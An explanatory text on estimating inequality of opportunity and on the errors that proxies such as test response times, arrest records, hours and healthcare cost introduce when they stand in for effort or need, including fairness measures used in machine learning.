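Niehues and Peichl (2012), in *Bounds of Unfair Inequality of Opportunity*, devised a way to estimate an upper bound as well. They start from the fact that many circumstances, such as race and birthplace, never change. If their effects don't change either, those effects must be in the part of a person's earnings that stays constant from year to year.

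They used long-running surveys that interview the same Germans and Americans repeatedly, and kept people aged 25 to 55 who had work and had reported earnings in at least five consecutive rounds. For each person i in year t, they estimated

log earnings = β × effort + c(i) + year effect + remainder

Here effort means working hours, experience, years of education and industry. The term c(i), which economists call a fixed effect, is the person's constant level of earnings after allowing for those variables. Niehues and Peichl then treated all of c(i) as circumstance, used it to predict people's earnings, and compared inequality in the predicted earnings with inequality in actual earnings.

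This deliberately overstates circumstance. If Hugo is exceptionally diligent every year of his career, his diligence goes into c(i) along with his parents' education. Niehues and Peichl also calculated a higher estimate, closer to Roemer's view, which counts hours and education as circumstance to the extent that they correlate with a person's constant level of earnings.

| Earnings before tax | Lower bound | Upper bound | Higher upper bound |
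|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one year | 28.2% | 47.3% | 61.8% |
| US, one year | 16.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Germany, average over several years | 29.0% | 56.6% | 79.6% |
| US, average over several years | 30.2% | 70.0% | 74.9% |

For American earnings averaged over several years, circumstances could account for 30 to 75 percent of inequality. The gap between those figures consists mostly of lasting differences between people that the recorded circumstances don't explain. Some of these are probably unrecorded circumstances, such as inborn talent or a good primary school, and some are probably steady hard work. More years of data would not separate the two, because both persist.

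It is also hard to tell from the bounds which country is fairer. In a single year, circumstances account for a larger share of inequality in Germany than in the US on all three measures. Over several years, the lower bounds are almost equal, and which country has the higher upper bound depends on the version. The single-year share is smaller in the US mainly because the US has more inequality that isn't linked to recorded circumstances. Inequality linked to those circumstances is about the same in both countries, with a mean log deviation of 0.07 in Germany and 0.06 in the US, but total inequality is 0.26 in Germany and 0.35 in the US.

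The upper bound also doesn't cover everything people cannot control. The method counts only what stays constant over time as circumstance, so it leaves out the loss when a factory closes and a worker misses half a year's pay. When Niehues and Peichl counted all such unexplained variation as good or bad luck, the upper bound for single-year earnings hardly changed for Germany as a whole but rose a good deal for the US.

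### Letting an algorithm choose the types

Adding every circumstance in the survey would raise the lower bound, but part of the increase could be due to chance, especially in a small sample. If Rita, Nilo, Lia and Hugo are the only people in the survey, and each was born in a different month, sorting them by month of birth also "explains" 100 percent of the inequality. A model that fits chance features of its sample in this way is overfitted. The effect is weaker in a larger survey but still matters. If researchers divided 1,000 people at random into 100 types of equal size, the types would account for about 10 percent of the variance in earnings by chance.

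So unrecorded circumstances push the estimate down, and overfitting pushes it up. Researchers used to settle the balance by hand, for example by deciding whether to group parents' education into three levels or six. Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023), in *The roots of inequality*, propose leaving the choice to machine learning. One of their methods is a type of regression tree, which an algorithm builds in steps:

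1. Test whether any of the recorded circumstances is associated with income in the sample.
2. If none passes a test of statistical significance, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the circumstance with the strongest association and divide the sample in two at the point where incomes differ most clearly.
4. Repeat the process within each part. The groups that remain at the end are the types.

The algorithm might divide people born in cities by their mother's education and people born in villages by their father's occupation, if those are the characteristics along which their outcomes differ. It makes only as many types as the sample can support, which limits overfitting. But with a small survey it may stop dividing people early and miss circumstances that matter.

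A single tree can change a lot if a few people drop out of the survey. Brunori and colleagues therefore also use forests, in which the algorithm grows many trees on random parts of the data and averages their predictions. The average is more stable, but it does not give one simple list of types. When they applied their methods to 31 European countries, they found that the arbitrary modelling choices in older methods could bias both the estimates and the ranking of countries.

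A forest avoids fitting noise by pulling its predictions towards the average, which can make people's prospects look more equal than they are. To address this, economists have developed debiased estimators, which predict each person's income with a model fitted to other people's data, then correct the inequality measure for the likely effect of the remaining prediction errors. These estimators address the algorithm's errors, but they can't account for circumstances missing from the survey.

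In *Inequality of opportunity and intergenerational persistence in Latin America*, Brunori, Ferreira and Neidhöfer (2025) applied two data-driven methods to 27 surveys conducted in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. They conclude that between 44 and 63 percent of inequality is inherited, and in most cases more than half. According to a summary of the study, the share is below 50 percent in Argentina and Colombia and around 60 percent in Brazil and Guatemala.

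These shares are higher than the quarter to a half that Ferreira and Gignoux found, but that doesn't mean opportunities in the region have become less equal. The studies cover different sets of countries and use different methods, and changing only the inequality measure can double the share, as in the example of the four workers. Brunori and his co-authors think their figures are probably still too low, because their methods divide people into fairly few types.

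### Can the share be too high?

The estimates show only that people's backgrounds predict the inequality, although the word "inherited" suggests that backgrounds caused it. Ackermans, a philosopher who has examined these methods, argues that because of this difference, a measured share can be higher than the true one even if researchers have recorded every circumstance and have a perfect sample.

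This can happen through a common cause. In one of his examples, ambitious pupils get into more prestigious schools and also become more productive workers. Society counts the school as a circumstance and holds people responsible for their productivity, but puts ambition in neither category. Suppose employers pay only for productivity, so the school has no effect on pay. If each extra point of ambition moves a pupil up one step in school prestige and later adds $2,000 to their pay, a regression of pay on prestige will give a coefficient of $2,000 per step. The simulation that gives everyone the same school then also removes all the differences in productivity and counts them as inequality of opportunity.

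Changes in the population can also create a false link between circumstances and pay. Ackermans imagines two occupations, treated as circumstances, in which pay depends only on hours worked. To put numbers on his example, suppose each occupation has equal numbers of people working 30, 40, 50 and 60 hours a week at $20 an hour. A late-evening accident then kills everyone in the first occupation who works 60 hours. Average weekly pay among the survivors there falls from $900 to $800, while in the other occupation it stays at $900. The usual method now finds inequality of opportunity, although every survivor can still earn $20 for each hour they choose to work.

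Migration can have a similar but smaller effect. If the hardest-working people from poor regions move abroad, those who stay will make a poor background look more damaging than it is, and less damaging if the hardest-working people from rich regions leave instead. Niehues and Peichl may have found a similar distortion in the American data. Non-white workers earned less than white workers over several years, but the single-year data showed no such effect. They suggest that this is because Black Americans are more likely to be out of the labour force or in prison, and therefore missing from a sample of people in work. Their absence would make circumstances look less important than they are.

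Ferreira and Gignoux proved that an estimate with some circumstances missing is no higher than it would be with all of them included, but in the school example even the complete estimate is too high. To correct it, researchers would need to know the common causes of people's circumstances and effort and have data on them. Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the bias worse. Ackermans claims only that nobody can tell from the available data whether published figures are far off.

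Roemer and Trannoy think a correlation between people's outcomes and something earlier in their lives is already informative about how much inequality of opportunity there is, though they accept that someone who advises a government on how to reduce it needs to know causes. Ackermans objects that they define inequality of opportunity as inequality "due to" circumstances, which he thinks only makes sense if "due to" means "caused by".

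Whether the estimate in the school example is too high depends partly on values. Roemer counts a group's typical effort as a circumstance, so he can treat the difference in pay between pupils of different schools as inequality of opportunity, and the estimate isn't too high by his standard. Someone who thinks people should answer for their own productivity would disagree.

Ackermans considers a more general form of that reply, which counts any common cause of a circumstance and effort as a circumstance too. He agrees that this would remove the common-cause bias and make the lower bound more credible. But almost any choice shares some cause with the chooser's background, so there is the familiar problem that people may be left responsible for nothing. This approach would also override society's own list of circumstances.

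The accident is a harder case for Roemer and Trannoy. Working in the first occupation did not make the survivors less willing to work long hours. The average fell only because some people are no longer counted, so it would be odd to call the difference an unequal opportunity for the survivors. Ackermans seems right that a correlation can mislead even about how much inequality of opportunity there is.

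A government can still use correlations to see which groups are doing badly. Ackermans himself suggests using the existing methods for this, then running experiments to find out why. But the correlations only justify saying that the circumstances in the survey predict about 28 percent of the inequality in German earnings, not that circumstances *cause* at least 28 percent of it.

### Why the share belongs to no one in particular

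Even if 21 percent were exactly right for the four workers, we couldn't use it to divide Rita's low pay between her parents and herself, any more than we could divide Ben's years of smoking. If Hugo's earnings doubled to 160, the group's circumstance share would rise from 21 to 36 percent. Rita's childhood, work and pay would be the same, so we couldn't learn anything from the rise about how responsible she is for earning 10.

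Circumstance and effort can offset each other in one person's income. Suppose a woman from a poor family earns exactly the national average. Her background may have cost her $15,000 a year, and she may have made up all of it by working nights. Someone who applied the national percentages to her distance from the average would be dividing zero, so the result would show neither the disadvantage nor the work.

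## What errors enter when a proxy stands in for effort?

To judge how hard Rita tried, an official would need a record of something she did, such as the hours she worked or the number of jobs she applied for. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe, and proxies for effort also pick up things that aren't effort. A simple model of one is

P = E + bC + noise

P is the recorded number, E is responsible effort, C measures how advantaged a person is, and b is how much each unit of advantage adds to P. Noise is the effect of chance events, such as a headache on the day of a test, which raise some records and lower others.

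For Roemer, bC includes the extra hours that advantaged students study because of their background. Barry would count those hours as E, but he would still need bC if advantage changed the record without changing what anyone did. For example, a student with a bad internet connection might study for three hours while the college's website logs only two.

### Three students with the same effort

In a hypothetical example, a college gives each student an effort score, and each unit of advantage adds 3 points (b = 3). Mia, Omar and Tess have all made the same responsible effort, worth 50 points, and for now the scores contain no noise. The college knows their parents' incomes but not whether anyone at home can help with the work. It adjusts for income by subtracting 3 points for each unit of advantage it can measure.

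| Student | Responsible effort | Measured advantage | Unmeasured advantage | Recorded score | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 50 | 3 | 3 | 68 | 59 |
| Omar | 50 | 1 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Tess | 50 | 1 | 5 | 68 | 65 |

Mia has 4 more units of advantage than Omar, so her recorded score is 12 points higher for the same effort. The adjustment removes 6 of those points but leaves the 6 that come from help at home.

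Tess has little money but a mother who teaches maths. Before the adjustment she and Mia had equal scores, which was correct. Afterwards Tess is 6 points ahead, because the college allowed for her low income but not for Mia's lack of a maths teacher at home. Adjusting for part of a person's circumstances can therefore make an individual comparison worse, even if it makes the scores fairer on average.

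A regression would do a little better than simple subtraction, since income partly predicts the advantages that nobody measured. But if richer students, like the ambitious pupils in prestigious schools, work harder of their own accord, a regression can also remove some of that effort along with the advantages. Roemer and Trannoy, in *Inequality of Opportunity*, see no easy way to correct for this in a regression.

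### Why an extreme score overstates the difference

Now add noise, and compare students only with others of the same type, so that advantage is equal. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in effort:

reliability = variance of effort ÷ (variance of effort + variance of noise)

When effort and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of how far a student's effort is from the average for their type is the score's distance from that average multiplied by the reliability. If effort and noise vary equally, the reliability is one half, so when a student scores 2 points above the average, the best estimate is that their effort was only 1 point above it. Very high scores usually come from a mix of high effort and good luck, and very low scores from low effort and bad luck.

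That estimate is still uncertain. If effort has a standard deviation of 1 point, there is about an 8 percent chance that a student who scores 2 points above the mean has made a below-average effort. There is about a 31 percent chance that a student who scores 1 point above the mean has made a greater effort than the student who scores 2 points above it.

The college can correct for noise by shrinking every score towards an average, but it has to choose which average. Suppose Kim and Lou both score 60, and Kim's type averages 50 while Lou's averages 40. If the scores have a reliability of one half, shrinking each towards the average for its type gives 55 for Kim and 50 for Lou. These are the college's estimates of effort if the difference between the types reflects real effort. If the difference is all circumstance, as Roemer's rule assumes, the college should instead compare each estimate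 with the type's average, which puts Kim 5 points above hers and Lou 10 above his. So the same score of 60 ranks Kim higher under the first assumption and Lou higher under the second.

Some groups' records may also be noisier than others'. Students who share a computer with their siblings might have patchy logs with a reliability of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for everyone else. If a student scores 2 points above average, the estimate of their extra effort is then 1 point if their log is patchy and 1.6 points otherwise. If the college skips this correction, students with patchy logs will be over-represented among both its highest and its lowest scorers, because noise spreads their scores out.

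### Fast answers on tests

Computers time every answer on a digital test, so researchers have a great deal of data on how long students spend. Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort in 2005. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, describe how it works:

1. Set a minimum time for each question, below which nobody could have read and considered it.
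2. Mark any faster answer as a rapid guess.
3. Calculate the share of a student's answers that were not rapid guesses.

A student who guesses rapidly on 3 questions out of 20 has a response-time effort of 0.85. Researchers often count students as engaged only if they score above 0.9.

Response time is still used as a measure of effort. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes a survey that gave students credit for taking part, which tempted some of them to click through at random. To find them, the researchers flagged every answer that took less than five seconds. They call response time an imperfect metric because students could leave the page during the survey. A student who opened a question, left for a few minutes and then guessed would have counted as engaged.

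The choice of minimum time also affects how many answers are counted as guesses. Welling and colleagues report that studies of large assessments have found rapid-guessing rates from under 1 percent to nearly 20 percent, depending partly on the method. A single minimum for all questions does not account for how much reading each one requires. Analysts who instead set minimums by looking at the distribution of response times tend to set them too high, so they mark some serious answers as guesses.

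Even when a student really has guessed, she may not have lacked effort. Rapid guessing is more common among less able students and on harder questions. Wise found more of it on questions that involve more reading or look more taxing, according to The Hechinger Report's *Researchers can detect when students aren't exerting effort on computerized tests*. A student who sees at once that she can't do a question loses nothing by guessing and moving on. The measure therefore underrates the effort of students who have learned less, including those who went to worse schools.

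That matters when groups differ in test effort. In a sample James Soland describes in Brookings' *Student test engagement and its impact on achievement gap estimates*, Black high-school students were almost 10 percentage points more likely than white students to guess rapidly often enough to affect their scores. *Are Achievement Gap Estimates Biased by Differential Student Test Effort?* (2019), from the American testing organisation NWEA, reports that the estimated achievement gap for Black students changed by an average of 0.09 standard deviations when Soland took test effort into account. The change ranged from 0.05 in fifth grade to 0.14 in ninth. Soland has said that it is hard to quantify how much of the gap is due to effort, and has called for more research into why test effort differs by race.

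Other signs of disengagement don't settle the matter, because they are often inconsistent with each other. *Developing Measures of Engagement in PISA* (2022) compared several in data from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It found little consistency among them, except that students who guessed rapidly on the test also tended to skip questions in the background questionnaire. Another sign, "straightlining" (giving the same response to a whole set of statements, even when they contradict each other), was somewhat less common in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022 across 23 countries. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* takes this as a sign that students were no less engaged than before, but because the measures are so inconsistent, it is weak evidence about how hard students tried on the test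 itself.

### Slow answers

Even if very fast answers suggest low effort, slow ones don't necessarily suggest high effort, because students also slow down when they are stuck. In *Time Well Spent?*, Borghans, Diris and Tavares (2025) address this problem using data from almost 15,000 ninth-graders in the Dutch province of Limburg. The software put questions in a random order within each part of the test, and students spent less time on later questions. The researchers could therefore compare answers to the same question from students who had more or less time for it because of where it appeared.

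Ten extra seconds on a question raised the chance of full marks by about 3 percentage points in maths and reading, but had no effect on an IQ test. Ordinary comparisons gave much smaller effects in maths and reading, because they mixed careful students with struggling ones. Students with a parent who had finished higher education spent longer on each question. Borghans and colleagues calculate that if both groups spent equal time, the gap between these students and the rest would shrink by 27 percent in reading and 21 percent in maths.

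The method assumes that a question's position affects scores only through the time students spend on it. If tired students also think less clearly, some of the apparent effect of time is due to tiredness.

Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, give reasons to take tiredness seriously. In an experiment with 1,636 pupils at low-income primary schools in India, they gave some pupils 10 to 20 hours of practice at concentrating, using either maths problems or games such as mazes. On later tests, pupils who hadn't practised were about 12 percent less likely to answer a question correctly at the end than at the start. Practice reduced the decline in the second half by 22 percent, and the games worked as well as the maths. When the researchers offered toys as prizes on some tests, pupils with a chance of a prize did much better at the start but declined just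 as fast.

So fading at least partly reflects a lack of practice rather than unwillingness. Brown and colleagues also found that on international tests, Black and Hispanic students in the United States fade 72 percent faster than white students, and that more advantaged students spend more of the school day working on their own. A college that treated a poor finish as giving up would underrate students whose schools had given them little chance to practise concentrating.

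In *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make slow answers more informative by adjusting for the difficulty of each step. They used logs from 794 students at six American schools who were learning algebra with tutoring software. Stronger students who typically took longer learned more from each step they completed, but among weaker students, taking longer had little connection with learning or even went with learning less.

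The equation above can't represent this, because in it a higher record indicates more effort for everyone. Borchers and colleagues suggest that slow work by stronger students reflects careful thought, and slow work by weaker ones reflects idling or unproductive struggle. But idling takes little effort, while struggling takes a lot. A boy who spends two minutes struggling with a math problem and learns nothing has tried harder than a girl who spends two minutes on her phone, yet their logs may look the same.

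### Paying students to try

Another approach is to offer students a reward, on the day of a test, for scoring well. If they are already doing their best, the reward shouldn't improve their scores, so any improvement suggests they were holding back. Gneezy, List and colleagues tested this in two American high schools and four in Shanghai (*Measuring Success in Education*, 2019). The reward substantially improved scores in the American schools but not in the Shanghai schools.

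In a 2017 draft, which covered only three of the Shanghai schools, 447 American and 280 Chinese students took a 25-question maths test. Just before it began, the researchers gave students in the reward groups $25, or roughly the same amount in Chinese currency, and said they would take back one twenty-fifth for every question the student didn't answer correctly. Nobody had time to study, so the money could only affect effort during the test. Gneezy and colleagues found that American students with the reward got about 1.4 to 1.6 more questions right, an improvement of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. They estimated that the same improvement on the 2012 PISA test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in maths.

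PISA's Andreas Schleicher told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed with the inference that testing without payment distorts comparisons between countries. The schools in the experiment were also not nationally representative. But because payment was assigned at random, the experiment is much better evidence of low effort than rapid guessing is. It shows that at least some American students could have done better that day.

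Like any comparison of groups, it can't show which ones. A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that someone was trying hard. A student who can't do the maths won't gain from trying harder, and a rich student may not care about $25. A college that judged effort by gains like these would overrate both students. Counting rapid guesses errs the other way for weaker students, by underrating their effort.

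### Smoking and weight

Roemer and Trannoy think effort is easier to measure accurately in studies of health than in studies of income, because health researchers can use lifestyle as a proxy. They have a point, since smoking is at least an action that a survey can ask about directly.

But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how hard someone has tried to stop. Ben may have attempted to quit six times and once lasted three months, while his neighbour has smoked just as long and never tried. The hospital's records list both as smokers. A man who has always disliked the taste of tobacco gets full credit for not smoking, though it took no effort. The proxy most underestimates the effort of people with the strongest addictions, because their failed attempts aren't recorded, and most overestimates the effort of people who were never tempted.

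If the answer affects treatment, smokers also have a reason to lie. The hospital could test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A test result is harder to fake than an answer, but a smoker who is using nicotine patches to quit would test positive too, so the hospital could mistake an attempt to quit for continued smoking.

Weight is a worse proxy because it is an outcome, not an action. Genes and some medicines, such as steroids, affect it, and two people can follow the same diet and lose different amounts. The error usually understates the effort of people who gain weight easily and overstates that of people who are naturally thin, but illness can reverse it. Someone who has lost 10 kilograms because of an undiagnosed cancer may look unusually disciplined. Weight-loss drugs further tie weight to income where patients must pay for them.

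Cut-offs discard more information. Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. A woman who lowers hers from 36 to 31 through two years of dieting still counts as obese, while a man who lets his rise from 22 to 29 does not. A system that scored effort by whether people are obese would rank his effort above hers.

### Arrests

An employer or a court may treat an arrest record as evidence of how someone has behaved. The CCC report gives future arrest as an example of a poor and potentially biased proxy for committing a crime. One reason is that arrests depend on where the police look.

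Consider two districts with 1,000 residents each, where 100 people in each commit the same offence in a year. Police catch 30 percent of offenders in the heavily policed district and 10 percent in the other. For simplicity, assume they never arrest anyone innocent.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Residents arrested | 30 | 10 |
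| Offenders among residents with no arrest | 70 of 970 (7.2%) | 90 of 990 (9.1%) |

Residents of the heavily policed district are three times as likely to have a record, although they behave no worse. The bottom row shows a less obvious error. A clean record is slightly better evidence of good conduct in the heavily policed district, because an offender there was more likely to be caught. A system that gave everyone with a clean record the same credit would therefore also slightly underrate the residents of that district who have one. If police sometimes arrest innocent people, heavy policing will also produce more wrongful arrests.

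More years of data might not reveal the problem. If the police assign patrols in proportion to past arrests, the first district gets three-quarters of the patrols. If that keeps the chance of being caught three times as high there, next year's arrests will again be 30 and 10, and the patrols will seem to be in the right place. The CCC report warns about feedback loops like this, in which an algorithm learns from data that its own earlier decisions helped produce.

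### Hours, clicks and unrecorded work

Hours worked may be the most natural proxy for effort in a job. Roemer and Trannoy consider it a good proxy for the self-employed but a doubtful one for employees, who may be stuck in part-time jobs, have to work overtime or lose their jobs. Recorded hours then understate the effort of people who want more work and can't get it.

Years of education have similar problems. Most schooling happens before Roemer's age of consent, and Roemer and Trannoy note that university depends on what came before it. They conclude that effort variables will contain noise and bias, and that researchers are probably safer comparing people by circumstances than by measured effort.

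Software can record work in much finer detail by counting clicks, key presses and other actions, as in earlier studies of effort listed by Borchers and colleagues. Those counts rise with clumsiness as well as diligence. An experienced accountant who fixes a spreadsheet with one formula logs less activity than a trainee who retypes every cell. Time the accountant spends thinking, or on the phone with a worried client, looks like idleness. Output is also an imperfect proxy for effort. Brown and colleagues found that the performance of full-time data-entry workers declined substantially over time, and more so among the more disadvantaged. If disadvantaged workers' schools gave them less practice at concentrating, as in India, a drop in output late in a shift may partly reflect their schooling.

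A good deal of effort is never logged. Dan's study records, for example, don't show the evenings he spends caring for his father. A job centre that counts online applications will miss the effort of a man who spends the week walking between building sites asking for work. It may also miss applications he started but couldn't finish because the website kept failing.

Missing effort of this sort always lowers the record, so averaging won't remove the error. It is also unclear how much Dan's caring should count. It is certainly effort, but if the college wants to know how responsible he is for failing an exam, it matters mainly because it kept him from studying. A single total for effort would mix these two roles.

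### When people know the score counts

The quantum computing researchers could use a five-second limit because their students had no reason to get around it. A student who knew that the college rewarded response-time effort could wait six seconds before every guess and earn a perfect effort score on a 25-question test in two and a half minutes.

The CCC report advises anyone who proposes a metric to identify the people it affects and how they might respond. Its discussion of automated hiring cites a website that tells job seekers which keywords to put in their résumés. Applicants who know about such advice can look better qualified without becoming so.

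Knowing how to raise an effort score is often an advantage in itself. If Mia's parents pay for a coach who teaches her to add 6 points to her score, and Omar has no coach, the gap between them grows from 12 points to 18, and b in the equation goes up. A college that estimated b before it introduced the score would then adjust by too little.

People can also respond to a proxy without trickery. If a company rewards staff for the number of calls they log, an honest employee may make more calls and spend less time helping colleagues. The number of logged calls rises, while total effort may stay the same or fall.

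A trial may not show a developer how well a proxy will work once people know it is being measured. Logged study hours might predict exam results quite well among students who don't know their hours are being counted, then predict them badly once some students start leaving the page open overnight. A college could switch to records that are harder to fake, such as video, but closer monitoring has effects of its own.

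### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-known case of a biased proxy in a working algorithm concerns illness rather than effort. Health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care. Health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

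Sick people tend to cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

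In the equation, need takes the place of E and access to care takes the place of C. Two people with equally bad diabetes might cost $8,000 and $5,000 a year because the second can't take time off work to see a doctor. An algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would still wrongly rank the first person as needing more help. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would miss this error.

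The finding held up when the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found an excess of 48,772 chronic conditions among Black patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased*. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended no longer using cost to predict who needs extra care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that they didn't want hospitals to give up on algorithms and had begun working with the developer on the problem.

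Later work looked at a related problem in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, which uses predicted spending to decide how much to pay private health plans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes research that set fairer spending targets for racial and ethnic groups and developed two algorithms to meet them. The researchers report that payments can become fairer without making the predictions less accurate overall. That is encouraging, but someone first had to decide what spending would be fair, and they couldn't work that out from data on past spending.

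Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the scores with medical evidence of how sick the patients were. A college or employer has no comparable evidence of responsible effort, but it can still detect some bad proxies. If a cashier's score falls whenever she works under a biased manager, or a student's rises when the college lends him a laptop, circumstances are affecting the score. These tests only cover circumstances that the institution has thought of and that change while it is tracking scores.

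## How have algorithms tried to measure effort?

Most of the proxies described so far come from records that schools, clinics and workplaces kept for other reasons. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have also defined effort mathematically, often so that an auditor can check whether an algorithm treats equally deserving people alike. Their measures fall into five kinds.

| Measure | What stands in for effort | Data needed | Main assumption |
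|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed score | Whatever the designer chooses, such as whether a borrower repaid | Outcomes and predictions | People with the same score are equally responsible |
| Learned weights | Recorded facts, weighted by people's judgments | Surveys comparing pairs of people | The judgments reflect responsibility |
| Distance to go | The smallest change that would reverse a decision | A model of how each change affects the decision | Equal changes are equally hard for everyone |
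| Change over time | The trend in a record, multiplied by disadvantage | Several years of records | Effort causes the trend |
| Share of an endowment | The fraction of their resources that people contribute | Each person's resources and contribution | The endowment is the only circumstance that matters |

### Treating the outcome as effort

By 2018 machine-learning researchers had several statistical tests of fairness, and none of them mentioned effort. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, by Hoda Heidari and three co-authors, showed that many of these tests correspond to an assumption about it. The paper defines an "effort-based utility", d, as the benefit a person should receive given only the things they are accountable for. Nobody can observe d, so the researchers assume that some function g produces it from things an auditor can observe:

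d = g(x, y, h)

Here x is the person's recorded features, y is what actually happened (for example, whether a borrower repaid), and h is the predictive model. If a is the benefit the person actually gets, their advantage is u = a − d. A model is fair if people with the same d have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

Everything then depends on g. One well-known test, equalised odds, requires a model to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Heidari and colleagues derive it from two substitutions, which look like this for a bank loan:

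1. Set a equal to the model's decision, so an approved applicant gets 1 and a rejected one gets 0.
2. Set d equal to the outcome, so someone who would repay deserves 1 and someone who would default deserves 0.

An applicant's advantage is then 0 if the model is right, −1 if it rejects someone who would repay, and +1 if it approves someone who would default. If people with the same d have the same chances of each advantage, every group has the same rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful approval, which is the definition of equalised odds.

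A bank that justifies the test this way treats everyone who defaults as equally accountable. One borrower may have gambled the money away while another lost her job when a factory closed, but both have a d of 0. Heidari and colleagues themselves warn that outcomes don't always reflect what people are accountable for, and may be "tainted by past injustices".

Other tests correspond to other choices of d. Statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, treats everyone as equally deserving. Predictive value parity, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a good outcome, treats the prediction itself as effort. The paper gives a case where this makes sense. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because the crash is largely a matter of luck.

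The choice matters because a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 60 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 5 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 60 of 65 (92%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

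The model satisfies equalised odds but not predictive value parity. Researchers had already proved that an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both when groups have different repayment rates. Heidari and colleagues interpret the conflict as a moral one, since the two tests rest on different assumptions about what people are accountable for, and usually at most one is acceptable in a given setting. Their interpretation may help the bank choose a test, but the bank has to decide what counts as effort before it looks at the 200 applications, and it could not learn from them that it had decided wrongly.

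The paper also proposes a measure that compares only the average advantage of each group, so an auditor never has to rank individuals by effort. But its demonstration on crime data from 1,994 American communities still needed a formula for effort-based utility. The researchers based it on the actual crime rate in mostly minority neighbourhoods and on the predicted rate elsewhere, and they say they made up the formulas for illustration.

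*Utility on the Brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged the fairness of an algorithm that allocates places in a job-coaching programme. Participants the researchers had prompted to think about benefits and deservingness chose different fairness tests from those without that guidance. The size of the racial gap depended on the test. The algorithm gave places to 88 percent of white job seekers and 67 percent of Black ones, a gap of 21 percentage points, but the gap in how often its predictions were correct was only 5 points (77 percent against 72).

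In this experiment, though, job seekers counted as more deserving if they would find work after coaching, because the agency's money would not be wasted on them. A man who applies for every vacancy but is unlikely to be hired would count as less deserving than one who hardly looks but whose uncle can offer him a job.

### Learning the weights from people's judgments

A designer who has no good grounds for choosing g can ask the public instead. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) did this for criminal sentencing in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*. They also renamed d "desert", because what justifies unequal treatment may have nothing to do with literal effort.

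They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each of them 25 pairs of hypothetical defendants. Participants chose the defendant who deserved more leniency. The researchers assumed that desert is a weighted sum of the facts about a defendant, and found the weights that best predicted each participant's choices. These were the averages:

| Fact about the defendant | Average weight |
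|---|---|
| Felony charge | −0.46 |
| Reoffends within two years | −0.41 |
| Prior convictions | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Not white | +0.11 |

A man's desert score is 0.19 lower than that of a woman who is otherwise identical, a difference about two-fifths as large as the penalty for a felony charge. Yet most participants called race and gender morally irrelevant when Yaghini and colleagues asked them directly. They may have allowed for circumstance, thinking that a non-white defendant with the same record had faced more obstacles, or they may have felt more sympathy for some defendants than others, and the weights would be the same in either case.

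The average also combines different political views. Liberal participants gave race a fairly large positive weight, while conservatives gave it a weight near zero. A court couldn't use the formula to sentence anyone, because it would need to know whether the defendant was going to reoffend, so the formula could only help to audit old decisions.

#### Drinking and kidneys

A similar method has produced weights for medical priority. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several combinations tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break the ties.

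Researchers first asked 100 people what a policy for allocating kidneys should take into account. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, came up 53 times as a factor that should count and five times as one that shouldn't. The researchers then described eight fictional patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

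To turn the choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each patient a score p such that

chance that someone chooses patient i over patient j = p(i) ÷ (p(i) + p(j))

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank has a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient who had five drinks a day has a score of 0.10. The model therefore predicts that about 91 percent of people (1 ÷ 1.10) would give the kidney to the patient who rarely drank.

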